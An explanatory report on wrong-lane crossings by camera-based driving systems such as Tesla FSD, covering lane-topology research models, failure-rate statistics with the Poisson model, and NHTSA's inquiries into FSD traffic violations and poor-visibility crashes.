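# Rare failures in camera-based driving systems: what one incident shows, and how to tell whether an update fixed it

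## Camera-based driving systems and how their failures are counted

A camera-based driving system is software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car using camera images, without lidar. The best-known example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). These systems complete most trips without trouble but on rare occasions make a serious error, such as crossing an intersection on the wrong side of the road. Judging how often such an error happens, and whether the next version of the software still makes it, requires some knowledge of how the systems work and a little probability theory, because an error that occurs once in thousands of intersections leaves very few cases to count.

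### Cameras, lidar and maps

A camera records a flat picture, from which the software has to work out how far away the kerb is, where the lanes run and which lane the car is in. Lidar measures distance directly by timing the return of laser pulses. Radar does something similar with radio waves, more coarsely, and also measures how fast objects are moving. Before opening a service, some companies also make a detailed map that records each lane and the movements it allows. A car with such a map has a record that the left lane at a junction is for turning only, even if the arrow on the road has worn away, so it depends much less on the arrow than a car without a map.

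Tesla's FSD relies exclusively on cameras and the software behind them, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls.) Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Amazon's Zoox use lidar, radar and detailed maps as well as cameras. Before Waymo opens in a new city, it sends out cars with human drivers to map the streets, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

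### Driving learned from examples

Programmers once wrote most driving behaviour as explicit rules. In current systems, much of it comes from a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns sensor data into a planned path. During training, a computer adjusts those numbers slightly, over many recorded examples, until the network's output is close to what good drivers did. Programmers may never write a rule such as "do not go straight on from a turn-only lane", so the network has to learn it from examples of drivers following it.

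Ordinary junctions appear very often in the training data, but a junction with an odd layout and half-worn paint may appear only a few times or never. The network may therefore have learned from few or no examples of the junctions where driving is hardest.

Learning also makes it harder to confirm that an error has been repaired. An engineer who corrects a written rule can read the new rule, but retraining a network produces a new set of numbers, and the engineer mostly finds out what they do by running them. Retraining may also change the car's behaviour at junctions that nobody had in mind. Engineers therefore have to test whether an update removed an error, and one test isn't enough because the car never receives the same input twice. The light, the traffic and the car's position in the lane all differ a little, so software that handles a junction correctly nine times can fail on the tenth.

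### Supervised and driverless

FSD in a customer's car is a supervised system, in which the software drives while a human watches and must take over when needed. This is Level 2 on the scale set by the engineering society SAE. NHTSA holds the driver fully responsible at all times (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). In a driverless system, nobody in the car has to watch the software or take over. Robotaxis, which carry passengers within a limited area without a driver, are Level 4.

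The same car can operate at Level 2 or Level 4, depending on how the company runs it. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater whose commercial form has no steering wheel or pedals, appears in crash reports at both levels. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* separates the crashes on Level 4 taxi duty from those in Level 2 tests with a test driver at the wheel. Failures at the two levels have to be counted separately because in a supervised car the human often takes over before an error is complete. Such an intervention leaves open whether a failure would have followed.

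In late 2026 all three companies carry passengers without a driver. The Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala reports that Tesla runs its robotaxis around the clock in eight cities in Texas and Florida, and with human supervision in San Francisco. Owners of ordinary Teslas still have to supervise their cars. Tesla's head of AI has said that some of them may be able to stop supervising in the second quarter of 2027, but only inside Tesla's robotaxi zones, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*.

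Waymo is much larger, with 15 markets and more than 500,000 paid rides a week (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). It has stopped using freeways in all its markets, after California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred it from California freeways in November (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County*). Zoox serves the public in parts of San Francisco and Las Vegas, in a vehicle with no steering wheel. It needed a federal exemption to charge for rides, and the exemption is capped at 2,500 cars a year (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*).

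### What counts as a failure

Failures are counted by failure mode, meaning a kind of error defined narrowly enough that two people watching the same footage would agree whether it occurred. Examples are going straight from a turn-only lane and entering an intersection on a red light. The most important failure mode here is the wrong-lane crossing, in which the car passes through or leaves an intersection in an opposing lane or in a lane not meant for the movement it is making. A passenger's video from Austin in 2025 shows a Tesla robotaxi making this kind of error.

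An edge case is an uncommon situation in which a system that usually works may fail, such as low sun behind a traffic light or two left-turn lanes where the road normally has one. The same edge case can lead to several failure modes, and a failure mode such as a wrong-lane crossing can also occur at an ordinary junction.

Each failure count also has to cover a single release, meaning one numbered version of the driving software. Adding up failures across releases mixes the behaviour of different networks and hides any difference an update made.

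### What to divide by

A count of failures means little without the exposure, which is the number of chances there were to fail. The failure rate is failures divided by exposure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reports robotaxi crash counts in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Researchers examined 736 public-road crashes that happened with the automation engaged and estimated that 22% were serious enough to report to the police. Of these, 89 involved Waymo cars and 10 involved Zoox cars. These counts don't show which company's cars are safer, because Waymo may have driven far more. Mileage was available only for Waymo, so the researchers could calculate a rate only for its cars. Of Waymo's 89 crashes, 64 happened in driverless operation over about 50 million miles, or roughly 1.3 per million miles.

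Companies and researchers mostly measure failures against miles driven because cars record mileage. According to the method notes for its safety figures, Tesla divides miles by collisions, the inverse of a failure rate, so a higher number is better. It also separates highway from non-highway driving. This matters a great deal for wrong-lane crossings, because a car can go fifty miles on a highway without a chance to take the wrong lane at an intersection.

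Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, uses the company's own reports in the blog post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* to show that non-highway driving rose from 36% of FSD miles in November 2025 to 42% in October 2026. If FSD had made the same number of wrong-lane crossings per intersection throughout, and a city mile had held as many intersections as before, wrong-lane crossings per mile would still have risen by about 17% (42 divided by 36). Someone watching only that rate would think the software had got worse. Counting wrong-lane crossings per intersection instead of per mile avoids this mistake.

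Counting crashes per mile distorts a comparison less when both groups drive the same streets. El Español reports that Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance on those streets. Both groups should encounter nearly the same number of intersections per mile, so that number should have little effect on the comparison.

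Companies rarely publish the number of intersections their cars cross, which is the drawback of using crossings as the unit. A tester can count crossings along a route or estimate them from the distance driven. At five intersections per mile, 2,000 crossings take 400 miles. A finer unit, such as crossings with a turn-only lane, would fit the failure even better but provide fewer observations.

Crashes, the numerator of a crash rate, are also hard to count. Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage, and 32% of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its own data and labelling prevented it from identifying FSD crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. A wrong-lane crossing on an empty road that causes no crash is even easier to miss.

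### The Poisson model

Suppose a release makes one wrong-lane crossing per 10,000 intersection crossings, and a tester drives it through 2,000. Each crossing goes well with probability 0.9999, so the chance that the tester sees nothing wrong is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%.

The Poisson model gives the same answer more conveniently, and covers any number of failures. Let m be the failure rate times the exposure, which is the average number of failures to expect. The chance of exactly k failures is then

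e^(-m) m^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). In the example m is 2,000/10,000 = 0.2, and the chance of no failure is e^(-0.2), again about 82%. Five times as much driving makes m equal to 1:

| Failures seen | 2,000 crossings (m = 0.2) | 10,000 crossings (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.9% | 36.8% |
| 1 | 16.4% | 36.8% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 18.4% |
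| 3 or more | 0.1% | 8.0% |

Even after 10,000 crossings, with one failure to expect on average, more than a third of testers would see none.

The model assumes that every crossing carries the same risk of failure (a constant rate) and that a failure at one crossing makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely (independence). Real driving violates both assumptions to some degree, so the model's results can mislead.

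If all the failures come from one intersection in a thousand, and the car errs there one time in ten, the average over all intersections is still one failure per 10,000 crossings. If a tester drives a fixed route with 20 intersections a hundred times, the expected number of failures is still 0.2. But about 98% of such testers will have no bad intersection on their route and will see no failures, while the other 2% will see around ten each, so both groups would misjudge the average. The Poisson model works best when the crossings are spread over many different places and all belong to one release.

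A measured rate also needs an estimate of how far chance could have moved it, usually a 95% interval. Over many separate sets of data, the method that produces this range would enclose the true rate at least 95% of the time. Loosely, the interval contains the rates that are consistent with the data. With 4 failures in 40,000 crossings, the measured rate is one per 10,000, and the Poisson interval runs from about one per 37,000 to one per 3,900, a ninefold spread. Waymo's 64 crashes in 50 million miles give a proportionally much narrower interval, from 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles. The interval narrows as the number of failures grows, and for a rare failure that number stays small through a great deal of driving. The interval accounts only for chance, not for unreported failures or clusters like the one above.

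### From complaint to recall

In the United States, many public counts of these failures come from NHTSA's defect inquiries, which can begin with owner complaints, the crash reports that companies must file about automated driving, or a formal petition. In September 2026, someone petitioned the agency about Tesla robotaxis allegedly speeding in school zones, with three video links as evidence. NHTSA opened a file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), to decide whether to grant the petition. The agency has 120 days from receipt to decide (UA.News, *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*), and a defect investigation starts only if it grants the petition.

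An NHTSA investigation begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which the agency gathers reports, questions the manufacturer and assesses how widespread and dangerous the problem is. Its inquiry into traffic violations by FSD began this way in October 2025. If the agency is still concerned, it moves on to an engineering analysis, a closer technical study. NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation of FSD crashes in glare, fog and other poor visibility in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis seventeen months later, in March 2026, with nine incidents listed. The agency can close an inquiry at any stage if it finds no defect.

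The last step is a recall, which legally means that the manufacturer declares a safety defect, notifies the owners and provides a free remedy. It may do so on its own initiative, long before an investigation ends. The law does not require a trip to the workshop. When the defect is in the software, the remedy can be a new release that the car downloads wirelessly, often while parked overnight. Recent robotaxi recalls have concerned software defects in how the cars drive. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* lists one by Zoox, whose cars failed to identify smoke, and one by Waymo, after several of its taxis drove into flooded streets.

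Companies also release safety-related updates without a recall, as Tesla did when it sent existing cars software to detect impaired camera vision. With or without a recall, showing that an update works requires a new count of failures over enough crossings, because the paperwork confirms only that the update was released.

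## Why a car takes the wrong lane at an intersection

Suppose a car is in the left of two lanes approaching an intersection, and its route goes straight. A worn arrow marks the left lane for left turns only, and the right lane goes straight. The software has to work out which lane the route needs, read what each lane allows, find the lane on the far side that continues its own, then choose one path and keep to it. An error at any of these steps can put the car in the wrong lane, and the results may look identical on video.

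### Matching the route to a lane

A navigation route is mostly a list of roads and turns, so the driving software often has to choose the lane itself. *DriveAction* (2025) is a set of test questions for models that turn images and text into driving decisions. In one question, much like the example, the navigation calls for a right turn in 83 metres while the car is in a left-turn lane. The model must decide whether the car should stay in its lane, change left, change right or stop.

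A car at 30 mph covers 83 metres in about six seconds. If cars fill the lane to the right, or the line between the lanes forbids crossing, the car can't legally follow the route in that time. It should turn left, as its lane requires, and let the navigation system reroute. Software that gives the route too much weight will cut across the other lane or, as in the opening example, go straight on from the turn-only lane.

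A late change of route can also leave a car in the wrong lane, even if the lane was right for the original route. A passenger may enter a new destination, or the navigation may switch to a faster road, when the car is already between solid lines. A bystander's video would show the car taking the wrong lane but not the change of route that led to it.

### Reading arrows and signs

Finding the lines beside a lane and reading the arrow inside it are separate tasks. The survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the first "lane detection", which mainly estimates the shape of the lines, and the second "road marking recognition", which covers arrows, stop lines, painted words and lane-use markings. A system that does well at lane detection but badly at marking recognition can keep the car centered in a lane that doesn't allow the turn needed for its route.

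Wear, snow or standing water can hide a lane arrow. In a queue, the car ahead may cover it until the last few metres, when it is too late to change lanes. Software can also detect an arrow but misread it. In an example from *Retrieval-Based Interleaved Visual Chain-of-Thought in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (2025), a model that answers questions about driving photographs mentions the arrow but gets its direction wrong, and so picks the wrong lane. A model that also received a separate crop of the arrow read it correctly, which suggests that the first model had too little detail.

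### Joining lanes where there is no paint

Lane lines usually stop at the edge of an intersection, so the software has to infer which entry lane leads to which exit lane. Many systems do this with a lane graph. Each lane is a line with a direction, and a link between two lanes means traffic may pass from the end of one to the start of the other. In OpenLane-V2, a public benchmark for this task, the unpainted path across the intersection also counts as a lane. A left turn therefore needs one correct link from the entry lane to that path and another from the path to the exit lane. If the second link is wrong, the car can turn smoothly into an opposing lane.

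*TopoCurve* (Deaconu and Diosan, 2026) describes a recent model that predicts these links from six or seven cameras. It first combines the pictures into a grid of features seen from above. It then proposes 300 candidate lanes, although a typical scene contains only about ten real ones, and fits a curve to each. Finally, it gives each ordered pair of lanes a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the first is to lead into the second.

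The score depends partly on the gap between the end of one lane and the start of the other, and partly on whether the two point the same way there. Among connected lanes in the training data, the average cosine of the angle between them is above 0.97, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 14 degrees. Direction helps most at a fork, where several lanes start close together and the gap alone can't distinguish them. Both cues could fail at an offset junction, where the opposing lane may line up better with the car's lane than the correct exit does. If the network also gets the direction of traffic in the opposing lane wrong, it may link the car's lane to that one.

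OpenLane-V2 contains 2,000 recorded scenes, half from each of two older collections, Argoverse2 and nuScenes. It scores four things: lanes found (DET_l), traffic lights and signs found (DET_t), links between lanes (TOP_ll), and links between lanes and the lights or signs that govern them (TOP_lt). The overall score is

OLS = (DET_l + DET_t + √TOP_ll + √TOP_lt) / 4

On the Argoverse2 half, TopoCurve scores (0.339 + 0.556 + √0.307 + √0.330) / 4 = 0.506, usually written as 50.6. Taking the square root raises a link score of 0.307 to 0.554, so the overall score makes the linking look better than it is. On the nuScenes half, TopoCurve scores 51.2. Deaconu and Diosan claim the best results so far among camera-only models trained as a single unit.

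Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Refine Connections, Close the Gap*, tested several published models and built a second network that corrects their links. One of the models, SMART, also uses road maps and satellite images. The table gives scores on the Argoverse2 half.

| Model | Input | Lanes found | Links between lanes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopoNet | cameras | 28.6 | 10.9 | 39.8 |
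| TopoPoint | cameras | 31.4 | 28.7 | 48.8 |
| TopoCurve | cameras | 33.9 | 30.7 | 50.6 |
| SMART | cameras, maps, satellite images | 46.6 | 37.0 | 53.1 |
| SMART with corrected links | cameras, maps, satellite images | 46.6 | 40.1 | 54.3 |

To calculate the link score, the benchmark ranks each lane's possible neighbours by the model's own scores and gives credit when the true ones come near the top. A score of 30.7 therefore doesn't mean that 30.7% of the links are right. A lane that the model never found gets no credit. Wang and colleagues calculated what each model would score if it perfectly linked the lanes it had found. SMART's score would rise only from 37.0 to 40.9, so most of its shortfall comes from missing or misplaced lanes.

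Even a few wrong links can break a route. Wang and colleagues checked whether the predicted links connected the whole route that the recording car had driven, typically 70 to 110 metres, and counted only drives whose lanes the model had found. Between 5% and 9% of drives had a break with SMART and two camera-only models, TopoMLP and TopoLogic, compared with 61% with the older TopoNet. SMART had breaks in slightly more drives than TopoMLP despite a much higher link score, so a better benchmark result doesn't guarantee a better route through a junction.

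Scores also fall on unfamiliar streets. The standard test includes places that also appear in the training data. When Wang and colleagues trained TopoNet in some areas and tested it in others, its link score was 3.34, against 10.9 on the standard test. Even with perfect links it would have scored only 11.5, against 24.4 on the standard test, so the network was also much worse at finding the lanes themselves.

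These are research models trained on small datasets, so we can't infer a commercial system's error rate from them. A company with a large fleet can train on far more streets, though a rare layout may still be missing from its training data.

Another kind of model generates the lane graph piece by piece, using what it has learned about how roads usually look. *Generative Lane Topology Reasoning via Autoregressive Model with Geometry Prior* (2026) reports that this raised recall, a measure of how much of the real lane network a model finds, from 34.0 to 42.6. These learned patterns should help the model fill gaps when a lorry hides part of an ordinary junction, but at an unusual junction they might lead it to add a lane that ordinary junctions have and this one doesn't.

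### When the map and the cameras disagree

An accurate, up-to-date map could supply the links directly. Keeping it up to date is difficult because reliably detecting every local change to a road remains an open problem, according to *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Peng (2025), in *Uni-PrevPredMap*, lists other problems with maps: late updates, limited coverage and uncertainty about the car's own position. If that position is off by three or four metres, about the width of a lane, the car could look up the rules for the neighbouring lane.

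When the two sources conflict, the software needs a way to choose between them. *NavMapFusion* (2025) describes a model that combines sensor data with an ordinary navigation map. The model sometimes relied so heavily on the map that it left out parts of the road visible to its sensors. With more than 70% of the map's lines missing, it did worse than with no map. Deleting a random 10% of the lines during training made the model more robust to gaps and reduced its performance only slightly when the map was complete.

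Trusting the cameras too much causes the opposite error. If the arrow in a turn-only lane has worn off, the cameras don't detect one, and the car may ignore a map that correctly marks the lane as turn-only. *ReSMap* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines camera and satellite images, weighting each source at each point by the confidence of the prediction made from it. This helps when a camera fails, but it protects less against a source that produces confident but wrong predictions, such as a satellite image taken before the road was repainted.

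### Choosing one path

The car repeats these predictions as it approaches, and they can change from one moment to the next. In a case from *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025), a predicted lane divider disappears for a single frame, so the planner cannot choose between changing lanes and going straight.

Predicted links between lanes can also change from frame to frame. Wang and colleagues followed pairs of lanes that stayed in view for at least five frames and found that the predicted link changed between 10.5% and 24.5% of successive frames, depending on which of the four models they tested. At two frames per second, 10.5% is about one change every five seconds for each pair. The correcting network reduced SMART's rate from 10.5% to 6.4% but barely affected TopoNet's.

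A planner that can revise its plan at every frame may start towards one lane and then swerve towards another. If it chooses a path between two valid ones, the car can end up astride the centre line. A planner that never revises its plan will keep to a bad first choice even after the view has cleared. In another example from *Stability Under Scrutiny*, a hidden road edge comes into view as the car moves forward, and the planner correctly switches to a right turn. Designers have to set how much new evidence should change a plan, and any setting will be wrong at some junctions.

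### One network from images to driving

In many recent systems, a single network turns camera images into a planned path. It may still predict lanes or vehicles as an extra training task, but the path doesn't have to follow those predictions. If the car goes straight from a turn-only lane, engineers may have no separate output to check for how the system read the lane arrow or which lanes it linked.

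Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that training for these networks concentrates on vehicles, pedestrians and road shape, and neglects traffic lights and signs. They trained existing planners to locate and identify lights and signs too, and in some tests also gave the planners predicted lane links. In Bench2Drive, a simulator in which the car's actions affect what it sees next, one planner's success rate rose from 15.0% to 21.3% and another's from 35.0% to 39.6%.

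On a separate benchmark, NAVSIM-v2, a basic planner scored 25.1. Training it to locate lights and signs without identifying them raised the score to 26.2, and also teaching it what they mean raised it to 28.9. With traffic lights alone it reached 26.7, so the signs contributed too.

NAVSIM-v2 also has a score for driving in the permitted direction, which comes closer to measuring wrong-lane crossings. The basic planner scored 99.1 out of 100 in the first stage of the test and 84.2 in the second, which starts the car away from its recorded position to show how small errors build up. The extra training raised the basic planner's second-stage score only to 84.8, but it raised a stronger planner's from 91.9 to 96.1. The basic planner's drop between stages suggests that a small change in position can make a large difference, but the second stage also uses artificial images, which may account for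 part of the drop.

Tesla has described its design only in outline. At a presentation in 2022, its engineers showed a network that generated lanes and the links between them one at a time, using camera images and a coarse map. According to the release notes for version 12 of FSD, in early 2024, a single network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city driving. Neither account gave an error rate for lane choice.

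In December 2025, NHTSA was still asking Tesla how FSD handles conflicts between the map and the cameras (NHTSA, 2025). Its letter, part of an inquiry into traffic violations, cites 62 complaints, 14 mandatory crash reports and 4 media reports. Some of them involve cars that went straight from turn-only lanes or turned from through lanes. For each crash, NHTSA asked what the system had perceived, whether that was accurate and whether it contradicted the map. The answers could show whether the cause was a misread arrow or a bad map entry, which video usually can't show.

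### Why the same car may get it right the next day

At an intersection, a car may be choosing between lanes with nearly equal scores. If the correct lane gets 0.48 and the wrong one 0.52, small differences in light, traffic or position can reverse the result on the next pass. The next day, for example, glare may no longer obscure the lane arrow, or the car may wait behind a driver who takes the correct lane.

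The software release or the map data may also have changed. NHTSA asked Tesla for the exact location, local time, FSD version and map version of each incident, and anyone comparing two passes through a junction needs the same details.

Some failures are place-bound, meaning that they recur at one location because the cause is in the road or its map entry. A worn arrow, an offset exit lane or a missing turn restriction can affect many cars there, on different days. Other failures have causes that can occur in many places, such as a late change of route or a badly placed lorry.

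A release that often fails at one junction in a thousand can have the same average failure rate as a release that fails occasionally at all of them, but the repairs are very different. If the failures are all at one junction, an engineer may be able to correct a single map entry and then test that junction, whereas scattered failures need a repair that works everywhere.

Repeats at the same junction help to show whether a failure is random or tied to the location. If failures were scattered at random over 1,000 equally busy junctions, the second would have a one-in-1,000 chance of happening at the same junction as the first. In practice, some junctions get more traffic and people film some places more than others, so a repeat is somewhat weaker evidence than those odds imply.

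Many failures have more than one cause. A faded arrow may be readable except on autumn evenings, when the sun is low behind the junction. The failure then depends on the place and the time of day, so a test at noon will miss it. Correcting the junction's map entry may fix the failure there without making the network better at reading faded arrows elsewhere.

### Glare, fog and dust

The case against relying on cameras is strongest in poor visibility. FSD has a detection system that should recognise when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. NHTSA (2026) counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, in its inquiry into whether this system works. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. An alert that late leaves the supervising driver almost no time to take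 over.

Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The company has also said publicly, including on an April 2025 earnings call, that a new way of processing camera data eliminates the glare problem. When NHTSA upgraded its inquiry in March 2026, it did not know when the detection update had gone out or which cars had it. The upgraded inquiry covers more than 3.2 million vehicles, up from about 2.4 million, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

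NHTSA's summary doesn't mention wrong-lane crossings. Glare that hides a car can presumably hide an arrow too, but these nine crashes can't show how often that puts a car in the wrong lane.

### Are the cameras to blame?

Radar might have helped in some of those crashes, because it can detect a vehicle that glare or fog hides from a camera. Wrong-lane crossings are harder to blame on cameras, because cars with more sensors make them too.

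A June 2026 video in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo car caught driving in wrong lane amid World Cup traffic* (2026) shows a Waymo stopped to the left of a double yellow line near Century and Crenshaw boulevards in Inglewood. The driver who filmed it in heavy traffic said the car then cut him off and merged back into the correct lane.

The second case comes from Austin. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reports that a passenger in a Tesla Cybercab posted photographs in November of a Waymo stopped nose to nose with his car. The passenger wrote that the Waymo had turned right at the light directly into the wrong lane. The photographs show where the Waymo ended up, but the evidence for the turn is his account.

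Neither report gives a cause or a comment from Waymo. The Inglewood car may have moved over to get round the queue, in which case it had not misidentified the lanes. If the passenger is right, the Austin car made a wrong-lane crossing in the strict sense. Zoox, whose cars also carry lidar and radar, has issued a recall over lane crossings near intersections.

These cases show that cars that don't rely only on cameras also make this error, but they don't show whether Waymo makes it more or less often than Tesla.

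Extra sensors should help when the car has mismeasured its surroundings. Lidar can find a kerb or a raised median in the dark and measure the distance to the exit lane. Radar can detect an oncoming vehicle, which may prevent a collision even if the car is already in the wrong lane. Lidar can also detect road paint, and *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* treats this as one of the two main approaches to recognising markings.

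However, Zhang and colleagues say that lidar's readings of flat signs on the road surface are often too sparse. The planner scored 27.9 when they used lidar to locate lights and signs, and 28.9 when they estimated the distances from camera images. A one-point gap with one planner isn't much evidence, but it gives no reason to think that lidar would solve the problem of choosing a lane.

A car that takes the wrong lane may have measured everything correctly but misread an arrow, linked the wrong lanes, or switched back and forth between two plans. A current, detailed map can correct many misread arrows and wrong links, and it would help a camera-based car as much as one with lidar. It would do little if the route changes when the car is already between solid lines.

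## How rare failures are found

Somebody has to notice a wrong-lane crossing before engineers can trace it to a misread arrow or a bad lane link. Owners and journalists report some failures. Companies find others by searching their cars' recordings or by using simulation to look for conditions that make the software fail. Each method misses some failures, and a simple statistical estimate can indicate how much remains unseen.

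### Reports to the regulator

NHTSA opened an inquiry into traffic violations by FSD (PE25012) on 7 October 2025, citing 58 incidents. Of these, 44 came from owners' complaints and 14 from news stories and the crash reports that Tesla must file under a 2021 federal order. Fourteen of the 58 incidents were crashes, which injured 23 people and killed no one. The inquiry covered about 2.9 million cars when it opened.

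NHTSA also counted the reports by type of error:

| Alleged error | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light ignored or misread | 18 | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| Opposing lane or wrong-way road | 18 | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| Straight on from a turn-only lane, or a turn from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 |

Some incidents appear in more than one row and others in none, so it is a coincidence that the totals add up to 58, the number of incidents. NHTSA warns that some complaints alleged more than one kind of error. The rows contain 12 crash reports, but NHTSA lists only 11, so at least one of them is in two rows. The rows contain only 42 of the 44 complaints, so at least two complaints fit none of them.

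Wrong-lane crossings belong in the second and third rows. At most nine reports can be in both (two crash reports, six complaints and one media report), so the two rows cover between 24 and 33 separate reports. Some of these may describe a car that crossed a double yellow line while going straight, perhaps nowhere near an intersection, so the number of alleged wrong-lane crossings could be below 24.

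An error gets into this file only if it causes a crash that Tesla has to report, or if somebody notices it and complains or writes about it. A driver who corrects the steering and carries on leaves no public record. Unlike a planned search, outside reports don't require anyone to decide beforehand what to look for. They can also reveal clusters. Several of the red-light incidents, for example, happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland.

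By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, according to its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The media reports include a long-term review in MotorTrend and a Forbes writer's account of a test drive.

Complaints rose from 44 in October to 62 in December, and reports of all kinds rose from 58 to 80. In *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, Ott writes that the 62 complaints were up from 58 reported incidents in October, but the 58 included crash and media reports. December's 14 crash reports are also not the same set as October's 14 crashes, because three of the October crashes came from complaints. The increase doesn't show that FSD was making more errors, since news of the inquiry may have prompted owners to complain about older incidents.

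NHTSA can open a file on the basis of very few reports. For the petition about Tesla robotaxis in school zones, it lists one complaint and three social media reports, in a fleet of about 1,000 cars. The social media reports came with the petition, and the complaint may be the petition itself, in which case all four reports came from one petitioner.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla for

Tesla holds most of the information that would turn these reports into a failure rate or an explanation. The main requests in NHTSA's December letter were:

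| NHTSA asked for | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Miles driven each month with FSD engaged, not engaged, suspended or in an unknown state | This is the exposure. FSD has no chance to fail on miles that a human drives. |
| Every related complaint, internal report, claim and lawsuit, with reference numbers that link them | It gives a fuller count, and the links show which reports describe the same incident. |
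| The FSD release and map version in each incident | Failures can then be counted by release, and a bad map entry can be told from a software error. |
| The time and coordinates of each incident | Repeats at one junction, or at one time of day, become visible. |
| A timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation | It can show what the software detected, which lane it was aiming for, when it warned the driver and what the driver did. |
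| Every related software change, with its date and any reduction in failures | Without these, nobody outside Tesla can check whether a change worked. |

The timeline has to start before the violation because the error often begins earlier. A car that goes straight from a turn-only lane may have chosen that lane several seconds before. NHTSA also wants to know whether an attentive driver could have prevented the violation, which depends on how much warning the driver had.

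Even with complete answers, NHTSA would need more data to calculate wrong-lane crossings per intersection for any one release. It asked for miles by month, but not by release, type of road or number of intersections. Several releases can be in use in the same month, so the agency could match each incident to a release without knowing how many miles cars had driven on that release.

Tesla's first difficulty was finding the incidents. It searched its records for words people might use to describe a traffic violation, and the search returned many unrelated items. On 12 January 2026 Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Nobody yet knew how many of them described a violation. Tesla expected to answer the detailed questions for about ten incidents a week, so if only 1% of the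 records proved relevant, the answers would take another eight weeks.

NHTSA moved the deadline for most of the answers from 19 January to 23 February. In March it gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its tests and software changes, according to NHTSA's second memo under that title (2026). Those answers were to cover only FSD (Supervised), so they may leave out changes Tesla made when the product was still called FSD (Beta).

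By early December 2026 there was no report that NHTSA had closed or upgraded PE25012, or that Tesla had issued a recall because of it. In March, NHTSA had upgraded a separate inquiry, into FSD in poor visibility, to an engineering analysis.

### Why 80 reports do not give a failure rate

About ten days after NHTSA's December letter, Tesla told owners that FSD had driven more than 6.7 billion miles, according to The Driven's *Tesla reveals over 10 billion km driven with FSD Supervised* (2025). With 80 reports, that is one report per 84 million miles. The exact date makes little difference, because Tesla's online counter showed 6.4 billion miles in mid-November (Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025)), which would give one report per 80 million miles.

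This is a rate of reports, and the failure rate depends on what share of failures drivers report. If they report every failure, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year with FSD would wait about 7,000 years for one. If they report one in 1,000, there is a failure every 84,000 miles, and if they report one in 10,000, there is one every 8,400 miles. Nobody knows the share, and it can't be worked out from the 80 reports. The reports also include red-light errors, and several may describe the same incident.

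Supervising drivers also prevent some wrong-lane crossings by taking over, so even a perfect count of completed crossings would understate how often the software would have made one on its own.

The mileage doesn't match the reports very well either. By late December Tesla's counter had passed 7 billion miles, including over 2.5 billion on city roads, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Hits Huge Milestone With 7 Billion Miles Driven* (2025). Most of the other miles offered few chances to take the wrong lane at an intersection. Tesla's total may also include miles in Australia and New Zealand, where FSD was on sale by then, while NHTSA's inquiry covers only cars made for the US market.

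The total also mixes many releases. Teslarati published yearly figures from Sawyer Merritt, who follows Tesla closely. They show that FSD covered about 4.25 billion miles in 2025, up from 2.25 billion the year before. The earlier totals were much smaller: about 670 million miles in 2023, 80 million in 2022 and 6 million in 2021. By these figures, about 41% of the miles driven through the end of 2025 came from earlier years, when the cars ran older software.

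Even the mileage for a single year is uncertain. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety studies supporting requests for regulatory exemptions, gives FSD's 2025 mileage as nearly 2 billion, less than half of Merritt's figure. The two figures may cover different countries or cars, but using the smaller one instead of the larger would more than double any per-mile rate for that year.

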